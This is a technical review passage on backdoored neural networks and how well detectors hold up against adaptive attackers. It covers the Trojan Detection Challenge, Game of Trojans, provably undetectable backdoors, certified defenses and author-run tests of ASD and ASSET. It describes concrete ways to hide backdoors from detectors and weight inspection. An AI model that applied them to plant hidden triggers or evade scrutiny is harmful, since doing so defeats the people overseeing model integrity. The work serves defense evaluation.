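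The third is MNTD, which the server trains on the attacker's own submission instead of on shadow models. The server divides the submitted and clean networks into five parts and tests MNTD on each part after training it on the other four. MNTD therefore learns from 160 labeled examples of the attack it has to detect. Someone who downloads a single suspicious model has no such examples, so beating MNTD here is much stronger evidence that an attack is hard to detect than beating a frozen copy.

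According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022), attackers also had help, because they could make five scored submissions a day for about three months. For the final ranking, they could make only five in total. The organizers also issued new attack specifications for the test phase, so each team had to train its networks again.

The organizers also supplied their own evasive attack as a baseline. It fine-tunes a clean network on poisoned data, whereas an ordinary attacker trains a backdoored network from scratch. Extra loss terms keep the result similar to clean networks. The attack also trains for trigger specificity, as the attacks on Neural Cleanse do.

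| Attack | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard backdoors | 94.1% |
| Organizers' evasive attack | 73.9% |
| HRI (third place) | 54.2% |
| NJUST (second place) | 52.6% |
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3% |

Against the winning teams' networks, MNTD did no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had completely fooled it while it trained on the attack. (Xu, Wang and colleagues' own attack had only to beat a meta-classifier with fixed weights.)

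### Rewarding scores below 50%

An AUROC of 50% is the worst a detector can do. At 10%, a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one only 10% of the time, so it scores *lower* 90% of the time (ignoring ties). A defender who flags low scores instead of high ones then has an AUROC of 90%. The competition's scoring ignored this. The figures below are invented:

| | MNTD | Accuracy detector | Random-trigger detector | Official score | Score after flipping |
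|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 51% | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Attack B | 49% | 20% | 10% | 49% | 90% |

Attack B wins the competition, although a defender could catch most of its networks by reversing the third detector's scores. The fix is to replace each AUROC *a* with the larger of *a* and 100% − *a* before taking the highest.

An attacker can end up below 50% by overshooting, as the overeager attacker did in the invented example of the noise detector. Training a network to ignore random triggers may make it ignore them more thoroughly than a clean network does, since nobody trained the clean one to ignore them.

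Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the metric encouraged participants to push the two fixed detectors below 50%. They add that all the winning attacks still beat the organizers' baseline after allowing for this, but don't give corrected scores. The 49.3% therefore doesn't mean that all three detectors were guessing, and corrected scores might change the ranking of the top three teams, who were only five points apart.

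A real defender wouldn't know in advance whether high or low scores from a detector indicate a trojan. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would avoid the need to know, but would cause some extra false alarms.

### New detectors against a finished attack

Other teams were building detectors at the same time. They trained them on 1,000 labeled networks. The organizers had planted backdoors in half of these, using an evasive method like their baseline. On a test set of the same kind, Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS had AUROCs between 63% and 74%, while the top three teams had AUROCs between 99.5% and 99.98%. The winner, Exness, trained simple regression models on summary statistics of the weights in each layer.

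For the final round, the organizers made 1,000 new MNIST networks and planted backdoors in half of them. They used the method of NJUST, the runner-up in the evasive track. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* apparently describes this method.

| Detector | AUROC in the final round |
|---|---|
| Di Tang | 100% |
| IUB | 100% |
| Exness | 99.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 60.3% |
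| MNTD | 49.8% |
| ABS | 49.0% |

The detection teams had no labeled examples of NJUST's networks. In Mazeika's forum post *Final Round Dataset* (2022), the organizers explained that they provided no training set because they wanted to test how well existing detectors coped with a change of attack. The teams did have the labeled data from the first round. If the organizers split it evenly, the main training set held about 125 backdoored MNIST networks. Teams could also add networks from the other tracks, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*.

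Detection teams also had two less obvious advantages. The rules let them use statistics of the whole unlabeled test set, for instance by clustering the networks or by labeling the clearest cases and retraining on those. Because the set included 500 backdoored networks from one attacker, clean and backdoored networks might form two visible groups even if nobody could classify a single network on its own. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether the winners did this. Each team could also make five scored submissions. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) warned that this leaderboard was "not intended for developing new detectors", but one score is enough to show whether a detector's predictions should be reversed.

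The detectors with perfect scores may have measured something other than backdoors. During the competition, a participant found a loophole in the detection track's networks, and the organizers added a rule banning features such as a software counter that records how many batches a network has trained on. Such a counter could separate clean networks from backdoored ones without revealing anything about backdoors. The weights might contain a subtler version of the same clue, because the organizers gave the backdoored networks a second round of training after the clean one. Clean networks fine-tuned on clean data for just as long would be a useful control, but Mazeika and colleagues don't describe one.

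They conclude that an attack's success against existing detectors does little to predict its success against new ones. They also suggest that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights. The first conclusion seems right, but the second needs a test that the competition didn't include. NJUST had optimized its attack against three detectors that use a network's outputs, while the winning detectors in the final round used its weights. NJUST's attack wasn't adapted to those detectors, and no attacker got a chance to respond to them.

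An attacker's obvious response would be to add Exness's layer statistics to the training loss. A later attack by Xu, Koffas and colleagues evens out suspicious neurons after every epoch, which suggests that attackers can reduce the traces that backdoors leave in the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) extended weight-based detection with a linear classifier. Its tests used datasets from the challenge and from TrojAI, a US government program that runs similar competitions. The backdoored networks in both were finished before the classifier existed.

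### Retraining in turn

Two papers called *Game of Trojans* let both sides keep moving. Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022), in *Game of Trojans*, set up a game between a backdoored model with weights θ_T and a detector *h* with weights θ_D. The detector receives a model's output *z* for a random input and estimates the probability that it came from a clean model. Writing z_T for outputs of the backdoored model and z_C for outputs of a clean one, the game is

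min over θ_T, max over θ_D: E[log(1 − h(z_T))] + E[log h(z_C)] + E[ℓ(x_T, y_T)] + E[ℓ(x, y)]

where E is an average. The first two terms reward the detector for telling the models apart. The last two are the ordinary classification losses on triggered and clean data, which concern only the attacker. In each round the detector takes a training step on fresh random inputs, and then the model takes one. Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding works in a similar way, but their discriminator compares two kinds of input to one model, while this detector compares two models.

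Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues prove that the attacker wins. Let q_T(z) and q_C(z) be how often each kind of model produces the output *z*. For a given backdoored model, the best possible detector is

h(z) = q_C(z) / (q_T(z) + q_C(z))

For example, if an output is three times as common among clean models, the best estimate is 0.75. With this detector, the first two terms add up to at least 2·log(½) ≈ −1.39. They reach that minimum only when q_T = q_C, which means the two models' outputs have the same distribution and the detector always returns 0.5.

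In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and satellite photographs, the detector returned about 0.5 for these backdoored models, which the paper counts as 100% evasion. It also returned 0.5 for clean models. On CIFAR-10 it missed an ordinary backdoor too, so a detector that keeps retraining against the newest attack may get worse at catching old ones.

In a second paper titled *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) ran the game against MNTD for 20 rounds and measured the AUROC at two points. The "attacker last" score uses the detector from the previous round, and the "defender last" score uses the detector after it has been retrained on the attacker's latest models.

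| Data and trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Attacker last | Defender last | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% | 0.1 points |
| MNIST, blended | 100% | 0% | 83.1% | 0.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.6% | 0% | 87.8% | 0.3 points |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 93.8% | 0% | 86.6% | 5.3 points |
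| Spoken commands, short noise | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% | 8.5 points |
| Spoken commands, blended | 99.9% | 0% | 75.3% | 9.0 points |

(CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

A detector with an AUROC of 0% separates the two groups perfectly but with the labels reversed, so flipping its output would make it a perfect detector. Counting the zeros as total victory for the attacker therefore repeats the competition's scoring mistake. To be safe from flipping, an attacker would have to keep the AUROC near 50%.

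The theory also predicts something else. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues argue that the solution of the game is an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its weights. The AUROC should then be 50% no matter who moves last. In seven of the eight tests, one more round of retraining took the detector from 0% to between 62% and 88%, so 20 rounds had not reached the equilibrium. (In the eighth, the retrained detector was wrong more often than right, which they don't explain.)

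The proof leaves out some things that matter in practice. It allows the detector to be any function and the backdoored model to produce any distribution of outputs. It treats evasion and classification as separate because one depends on random inputs and the other on real data, but the same weights determine both. The nine-point drop in accuracy on spoken commands suggests that the two goals compete, and a buyer might notice a drop that large. The attacker in the 2022 paper also knows the mean and standard deviation of the detector's random inputs.

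Most importantly, the proof covers only a model's outputs on those random inputs. It doesn't cover inputs that contain the trigger, where a backdoored model must differ from a clean one, or detectors that look at hidden layers or weights, as the winners of the final round did.

The 2024 paper also reports evading Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR (a variant of Neural Cleanse), and presents this as evidence that the attack works largely regardless of the detector. But for these tests the attacker switched to a trigger that shifts every class to the next one, a kind of backdoor these detectors weren't designed to find. The AUROCs near 50% probably result more from that choice than from the game.

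### Reporting the order of moves

On MNIST with a patch trigger, MNTD had an AUROC of 99.8%, 0% or 62.3%, depending on who had adapted to whom. A single figure for performance "against adaptive attacks" is hard to interpret unless readers are told whether the attacker or the defender adapted last.

An evaluation should also state what each side could still change. In both the evasive track and the final round, newer methods were tested against older ones and won. In the evasive track, attackers revised their methods for three months, while the server retrained MNTD's weights after every submission but kept its years-old design. In the final round, the detectors were new and the attack was fixed.

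Readers also need to know how many labeled examples of the other side's work the last mover had, how many scored attempts it had, and whether the detector judged models one at a time or as a batch. Any AUROC below 50% should come with its flipped value (100% minus the AUROC).

In practice, either side can move last. An attacker can run every published scanner on a model before uploading it, and so moves last against those versions. But the attacker can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can check their copies again with next year's scanner. A scanner's developers could report two AUROCs, one for the released scanner on models trained to evade it and one for the scanner after retraining on such models. Users could use the first to judge how well the released scanner will work on models uploaded after its release, and the second to judge how much an update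 could still catch.

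## Rules borrowed from adversarial-example research

Researchers who study adversarial examples ran into the problem of the last mover several years before the Trojan Detection Challenge and wrote rules for dealing with it. The attacker they study alters inputs to fool a finished, honestly trained model. Many of the rules also work for backdoors, but some need changes because a backdoor attacker often has to act before the defender's model exists.

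### How adaptive tests became normal

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors had claimed, without proof, that their defenses resisted attackers with full access to the model. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient of the model's loss, and seven of the nine defenses only made that gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

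Thermometer encoding, one of the six defenses, replaces a pixel of brightness 0.66 with ten digits, 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually changes none of the digits, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the real encoding but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0%.

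In trigger inversion, the defender runs the gradient search and the attacker tries to spoil it, which reverses their roles in adversarial-example research. Backdoor defenders therefore have reason to try the remedies that adversarial-example attackers use, such as random restarts and gradient-free searches.

Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons into a checklist in 2019. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had such a test, and broke all thirteen, cutting accuracy under attack well below the published figures, though not always to zero. Many of the original tests had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed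 no new techniques, only attacks fitted to each defense.

The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on twelve defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

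### The checklist, item by item

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list blindly, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses fail at least one. Most of the items also apply to backdoor defenses.

Backdoor defenses need a stated threat model as much as adversarial-example defenses do, but it has to cover more. For adversarial examples, it can be little more than a limit on the change to any pixel, such as 8/255. For a backdoor defense, it has to specify whether the attacker supplies data or a finished model, how much data they can alter, whether they can change labels, what the trigger may look like and what clean data the defender has. An attack outside the defense's threat model can be useful research, but it doesn't count as breaking the defense. Tan and Shokri's attack on the two data filters is an example of such an attack.

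The rule to attack the whole defense applies unchanged to backdoor defenses. Several papers on fine-pruning broke it by leaving out the fine-tuning. The rule applies to the final test but not to the search for an attack. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, applied the adversarial-example rules to models that classify the nodes of a graph, including attacks that alter the data before training. During the search, they switched off filters and dropped loss terms that hindered it, then restored the full defense to measure the result.

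Trying simple attacks first also makes sense. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to find a first working attack on a defense that deletes links between dissimilar nodes, since an attacker can just add links between similar ones. Simple changes to a backdoor attack include using a fainter trigger, less poisoned data or a different learning rate. Veldanda and Garg got a backdoor past fine-pruning just by changing the hyperparameters.

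An adaptive attack that does no better than a static one is a warning sign. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attack, for instance by setting the weight of the evasion term to zero, so if the adaptive attack does worse, the search for it went wrong. There was a similar sign in the thermometer-encoding paper. Its adversarially trained model had 80% accuracy against the paper's own attack, which had full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial examples copied from another model, which require less access. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues then cut the model's accuracy to 30%.

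This sign would have been useful for backdoors too. Tang and colleagues' month-long attack on SCAn failed, which could have meant that SCAn was strong or that the attack was weak. Qi and colleagues later showed that SCAn could be evaded. In the adaptive test of CLIP-Inspector, the attacker did no better than a static one, so the test is weak evidence of how CLIP-Inspector would perform against better attackers.

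The comparison should use the attack success rate (ASR) *after* the defense, because evasion often lowers ASR on an undefended model. A tie is also ambiguous, since both attacks will fail against a good defense and succeed against a useless one. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking any new attack by running it on a deliberately weakened defense, because if it fails there too, the attack itself is flawed.

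Carlini and colleagues suggest testing whether an attack has converged by doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. A backdoor attacker can double at least two things, the length of training and the number of poisons or loss settings tried, and doubling the second can take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second.

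Convergence helps only if the attacker is optimizing the right quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. A detector's raw score usually isn't consistent, because an attacker can overshoot.

Releasing code matters at least as much for backdoor research as for adversarial-example research. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the ICLR defenses took five times as long as testing them. A backdoor tester should also release the poisoned datasets, backdoored models and random seeds, since retraining takes a lot of compute and may give different models. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered networks as a first test for new defenses. If a defense fails such a test, testers can skip the adaptive attack, but they still need one if it passes, because it has only survived old attacks.

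### What is different about backdoors

An adversarial-example attacker works on a fixed model. A poison-only attacker has to choose the dataset D′ before the victim trains on it:

maximize S(θ\*) over D′, where θ\* = argmin over θ of L(D′; θ)

Here S is the attacker's success, L is the victim's training loss and θ\* is the victim's final weights. Any change to D′ changes θ\*, so the attacker has to train a new model to evaluate each candidate exactly. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe two shortcuts. The attacker can design the changes against an already trained model and hope that they still work after retraining, or can compute gradients through the whole training process. The second shortcut almost always worked better.

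An attack can also overfit to one training run. Against one defense, Mujkanovic and colleagues found changes that worked only if the victim used the same random seed as the attacker's surrogate. They fixed this by training several surrogates with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the search.

The work each attempt takes also affects how much data a test produces. Attacking 10,000 images on one model yields 10,000 adversarial examples, but stamping a trigger on that many images measures only a single backdoor, though very precisely.

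There is no agreed limit on the size of a trigger. Adversarial-example papers plot the success rate against the size of the change, and a dip in the curve means the attack is faulty. A backdoor test needs two curves, one for the amount of poison and one for the size of the trigger. A dip in these curves may be real if the attack recipe stays fixed. Adaptive-Blend, for example, was easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images than with 150. An attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, so the curves should show the best attack found within each limit.

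The defender may also have secrets, such as a seed or a private set of clean images. Carlini and colleagues recommend first checking that the attack works with the randomness fixed, then letting it vary while the attacker averages over many draws. One of the ICLR defenses resized and padded every image at random, and its inventors called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and cut the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Similarly, an attacker who lacks the defender's clean images can practice on several sets of similar ones.

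### A protocol for activation clustering

Chen and colleagues did not run an adaptive test of activation clustering. The following protocol is one way to run one on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The numbers are suggestions, and the tester should choose the final values before starting.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | A defender who trains on untrusted data, filters it with activation clustering and retrains gets a model without a working backdoor. The attacker wins if the retrained model has an ASR of at least 50% and clean accuracy within 2 points of an honest model. |
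| Knowledge | The attacker knows the architecture, the clean training images, and the filter's code and settings: last hidden layer, ten components, two clusters per class. The filter removes a cluster if a network trained without it assigns more of its images to some other class than to their own label. The attacker doesn't know the random seeds. |
| Control | The attacker can alter images and labels, but not the training, the weights or the filter. |
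| Budget | Up to 150, 500 or 2,500 altered images, including any that keep their correct labels. The test-time trigger is a pattern with at most 20% opacity or a patch of at most 4 × 4 pixels. |
| Surrogate | Five networks with different seeds, each followed by the complete filter and retraining. |
| Objective | The highest average ASR of the *retrained* surrogates, within the limit on clean accuracy. |
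| Order of attacks | BadNets and the blended attack, then Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, then a search over opacity, number of images and share of correct labels. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when doubling the number of candidates raises the best average ASR by less than 2 points. Make no changes to the attack after that. |
| Number of models | For each budget, 59 new victims, each with newly drawn poison and new seeds. Another 59 networks trained on clean data, to measure false alarms. |
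| What to report | For every attack and budget: how many victims the attacker won, with a confidence interval; ASR and clean accuracy before and after the defense; shares of poisoned and clean images removed. Also the attacks that failed, the computing time, who adapted last, and all code, data and seeds. |

The smallest budget is included because Chen and colleagues tested classes that were 10% to 33% poisoned, while 150 mislabeled images are only about 3% of a CIFAR-10 class.

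The objective is the final attack success rate (ASR) because measures that take less compute don't consistently track it. For example, Chen and colleagues also suggest flagging a class if its silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the images split into two clusters, exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. An attacker could lower that score, but the reclassification step could still remove all the poison. The score might still help rule out bad candidates before the compute-intensive retraining.

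A tester would probably get an answer early, because the plain blended attack already got past activation clustering in Qi and colleagues' experiments. One success within the threat model is enough to refute the claim, so the tester would need to search for new attacks only if a defense survived the first two steps.

Each victim takes at least three training runs: one for the activations, one for the reclassification and one on the filtered data. Fifty-nine victims therefore take at least 177 runs per budget, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

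### How little a few runs prove

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If an attack evades the defense with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no evasion in *n* independent models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, with no evasion | Evasion rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
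| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A defense that catches all ten backdoored models in a test may still miss about one in four in general. This matters more when the attacker controls training than when they poison a website, which gives them only one try. An attacker who controls training can train ten models, run the detector on each and upload one that passes. With an evasion rate of 26%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the ten will pass.

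The calculation also assumes that the models are independent. Training ten networks on the same poisoned dataset shows only how much the result varies between training runs, and a different sample of poisoned examples might give a better or worse result.

### Certified defenses

More runs make the estimate for one attack more precise, but they can't cover an attack that nobody tried. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attacker within a stated bound can change a particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a simple version:

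1. Use a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any input into a number) to assign each training example to one of *k* groups.
2. Train a separate classifier on each group.
3. Let the classifiers vote on every new input.

Inserting or deleting one training example affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 30 of 50 classifiers vote "truck" and 10 vote "airplane". An attacker who switches nine votes from "truck" to "airplane" still loses by 21 to 19, so nine insertions or deletions can't change the answer, whatever the examples contain. (Altering an image counts as a deletion plus an insertion.)

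On CIFAR-10, the method could guarantee predictions for at least half of the test images against up to nine insertions or deletions. Adaptive-Blend alters 300 images, far more than this guarantee covers.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also limits how much the attacker can change each example. It bounds the number of altered training examples and the size of the changes to each image, each label and the test image. The attacker can't add or remove examples. The defender trains thousands of classifiers, each on a small random sample of the data with random noise added, and averages their answers on noisy copies of the test image. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each classifier gets 100 examples, about 37% of the classifiers get no poison (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the noise blurs whatever poison the others get.

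The method correctly classified and certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training data altered, on the easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. An earlier method could certify almost nothing beyond 0.5%. But the guarantee covers only tiny changes to each image, up to a Euclidean distance of 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white reaches that limit, and adding a white 4 × 4 square to a black background is a change of distance 4. The guarantee also requires the attacker to leave the labels correct, so it doesn't cover BadNets.

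Other certificates have different bounds. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) calculates limits on the backdoor success rate for ordinary training, without changing the model or the learning algorithm. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that a detector will catch poisoned examples whose trigger is *larger* than a certain size, and argues that smaller triggers seldom work in practice.

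With a certificate, the defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's method, as long as the attack stays within the certified bound. An attacker who uses more poison or a bigger trigger than the bound allows can escape the guarantee without knowing anything about the defense. Defenses based on voting or noise also require the defender to train the model, so they can't protect someone who downloads a finished one.

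### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in the finished model, and shows two ways to do it.

One type of backdoor can be added to any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the component determines the classifier's output. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. Like most of cryptography, this assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). However, someone who inspects the weights might notice the extra component.

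The other method hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain shallow networks with a random hidden layer. One of them computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ keep their random starting values. The malicious trainer draws these values so that adding a secret vector to *x* shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This changes the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, which flips the classification. Distinguishing these values from values drawn honestly is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the proof assumes no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random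 data varies slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

If these assumptions hold, no efficient detector, present or future, can find the backdoors. So no amount of adaptive testing could show that a scanner catches every backdoor a trainer might plant.

The result doesn't directly cover the networks people normally use, whose hidden layers change during training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own construction covers deep networks and gives the key holder a provable advantage, but it requires a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Its backdoor makes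 different inputs produce almost the same output, which is not a backdoor attacker's usual goal.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to practice with an attack on ordinary pretrained image classifiers, which had an attack success rate above 93% on CIFAR-10. They mask the backdoor by adding noise to the weights. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, a detector can't distinguish the result from a clean model *with the same kind of noise*. The proof doesn't rule out a scanner that detects the noise itself, though such a scanner would also reject harmless models.

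A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, which works if the trigger is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The client could also demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, as Hong and colleagues proposed. But the shallow-network attack only requires tampering with the random numbers, so the client would have to supply those numbers or check how the trainer drew them.

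## Adaptive tests run by the defense's own authors (2022 to 2026)

Papers that introduce a backdoor defense for image classifiers now often include a section in which the inventors attack their own method. They are well placed to do this, since they have working code and know where the method is fragile, but they also have the least reason to want the attack to succeed. It usually fails, which can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak. Which of these is true often depends on exactly what the attacker optimized.

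### ASD, a defense that sorts its training data

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, proposed a defense called ASD for someone who trains a network on untrusted data. ASD keeps two pools of images. The network learns from images and labels in the clean pool, but only from the images in the polluted pool, so a false label there can't teach it the trigger. On CIFAR-10, ASD fills the clean pool in three stages:

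1. Start with ten images per class that are known to be clean. Every five epochs, let the pool grow by ten images per class, choosing those with the lowest loss.
2. After 60 epochs, use the half of the whole dataset that has the lowest loss.
3. After 90 epochs, look for clean images that are hard to learn. Make a copy of the network, train the copy for one epoch on all the data with all the labels, and measure how much the loss on each image falls. The loss on poisoned images falls sharply, because a trigger is easy to learn. Add the images whose loss falls least.

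Against six static attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD left an average ASR of 1.1%.

### Searching for a trigger on a surrogate

A poison-only attacker can train a surrogate, use it to search for a trigger that should pass the defense as clean data, and put that trigger in the dataset, instead of adding an evasion term to the loss. The attacker hopes the trigger will have the same effect on the network the victim trains later.

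Gao and colleagues gave their attacker the whole dataset and the victim's architecture. The attacker trains an ordinary clean network *f* and looks for a pattern *p* that minimizes

(1/N)·Σ ‖∇L(f(x + p), y)‖ − (1/M)·Σ ‖∇L(f(x), y)‖

The first sum covers the *N* images that the attacker will poison, the second covers *M* clean images, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The published formula omits the bars ‖·‖, but it needs them or something similar to turn the gradients into a single number. The gradient determines how much a training step lowers the loss. If the poisoned images have small gradients, their loss should fall slowly, and stage 3 should misclassify them as hard clean images.

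The attacker ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each of which moved every pixel of *p* slightly in the direction that lowered the objective and then clipped any change beyond 32/255 per pixel. The pattern covered the whole image. The attack had an ASR of 99.8% without a defense and 1.4% with ASD. A second attack, which moved the average latent representation of the poisoned images toward that of the target class, had an ASR of 99.9% without a defense and 1.5% with ASD.

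The 99.8% shows only that a network can learn the trigger, which is also true of an unoptimized trigger such as a picture of Hello Kitty. The attack depends on ASD treating the trigger as harmless, and Gao and colleagues don't report how well the search achieved this, even on the surrogate. The second of the objective's two sums also has no effect on the search, because it doesn't contain *p* and so stays constant.

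The adaptive attack also did not clearly beat the static ones. Under ASD, the plain blended attack had an ASR of 1.6% and WaNet had 1.7%. All of these rates are close to the lowest value possible. A network with no backdoor and a clean accuracy of 93.6% misclassifies 6.4% of images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put about 0.7% of the images in the target class.

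There is better evidence that the attack itself works against some defenses of this type. Gao and colleagues also ran it against two older defenses, ABL and DBD, which sort training data in related ways. ABL had held all six static attacks on CIFAR-10 to an ASR of 5.1% or less, but the optimized trigger reached an ASR of 99.4% against ABL and 99.9% against DBD. Few author-run tests include a control like this.

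### Four more defenses

*Self-supervised cleansing*, the filter from *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, trains an encoder on the images without their labels, then removes or relabels images whose labels disagree with those of similar images. The attacker optimizes a patch that moves images toward the target class's average in a surrogate encoder.

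*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector to have a low loss on a small clean set and a high loss on suspicious training images, so that poisoned images end up with a high loss. In the paper's adaptive test, the attacker trains a copy of the detector and adds noise to each poisoned image until its loss on the copy is low.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public CLIP model to check whether labels fit their images. It also flags images that the network learns suspiciously fast.

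The decoy-shortcut defense from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* trains a small extra branch, meant to absorb the backdoor, next to the main network. The defender deletes the branch after training.

All the attackers in the table can alter the training data but not the training process, and all the results are for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the ASR of a similar static attack under the same defense.

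| Defense | The attacker knows | The attacker optimizes | ASR without defense | ASR with defense | Static attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Method, architecture, whole dataset | One pattern, for small gradients on a clean surrogate | 99.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-supervised cleansing | Method, architecture, whole dataset | A patch, for closeness to the target class in a surrogate encoder | 96.1% to 100% | 7.1% to 37.9% | 4.2% to 4.9% |
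| ASSET, white-box | Method, architectures, whole dataset, defender's clean images | Noise for each poisoned image, for a low loss in a copy of the detector | 93.1% | 58.3% | 2.7% |
| ASSET, gray-box | The same, except the architectures | The same | 91.3% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| CLIP-guided defense | Method | Nothing (modified versions of existing attacks) | 77.7% to 100% | 0.3% to 2.4% | 0% |
| Decoy shortcut | Method, architecture, clean dataset | Noise for each poisoned image, to keep a surrogate unsure of its label | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |

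(The ASSET rows are for BadNets, one of seven attacks that Pan and colleagues adapted.)

### Two attacks that worked better than the papers suggest

Self-supervised cleansing did worse as the patch grew. With a 3 × 3 patch, the ASR was 9.1% or 7.1%, depending on which of two rules the filter used to compare images. With an 11 × 11 patch, which covers 12% of the image, it was 33.4% or 37.9%. The paper concludes that the method "achieves robustness even under these adaptive attacks", although more than a third of the images with the 11 × 11 trigger were still classified as the target class. It doesn't report a static attack with a patch that large, so some of the increase may be due to the patch's size rather than the optimization.

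The white-box attack on ASSET raised the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 2.7% to 58.3%. Pan and colleagues elsewhere count a defense as failed if the ASR stays above 20%, and by that standard three of their seven white-box attacks succeeded. They then added an unlearning step, which trains the network against the labels of the images ASSET flagged, and the ASR of BadNets fell to 3.2%.

As with fine-pruning in 2018, the attack came before the added step, so it is a static attack on the improved defense. Unlearning also gives an attacker a new target, because it does damage when the detector flags clean images. Nobody had optimized for this damage, but in the white-box version of one attack, ASSET wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images, and unlearning then cut clean accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%.

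The attack could also be stronger if its objective required the trigger to keep working. The objective rewards only a low loss in the detector, and the noise weakened several triggers even without a defense. WaNet's undefended ASR fell from 99.4% to 41.2%. The undefended ASR of Narcissus, a clean-label attack (one that leaves every label correct), fell from 99.7% to 25.3%. For those triggers, a low ASR after the defense is weak evidence that ASSET works.

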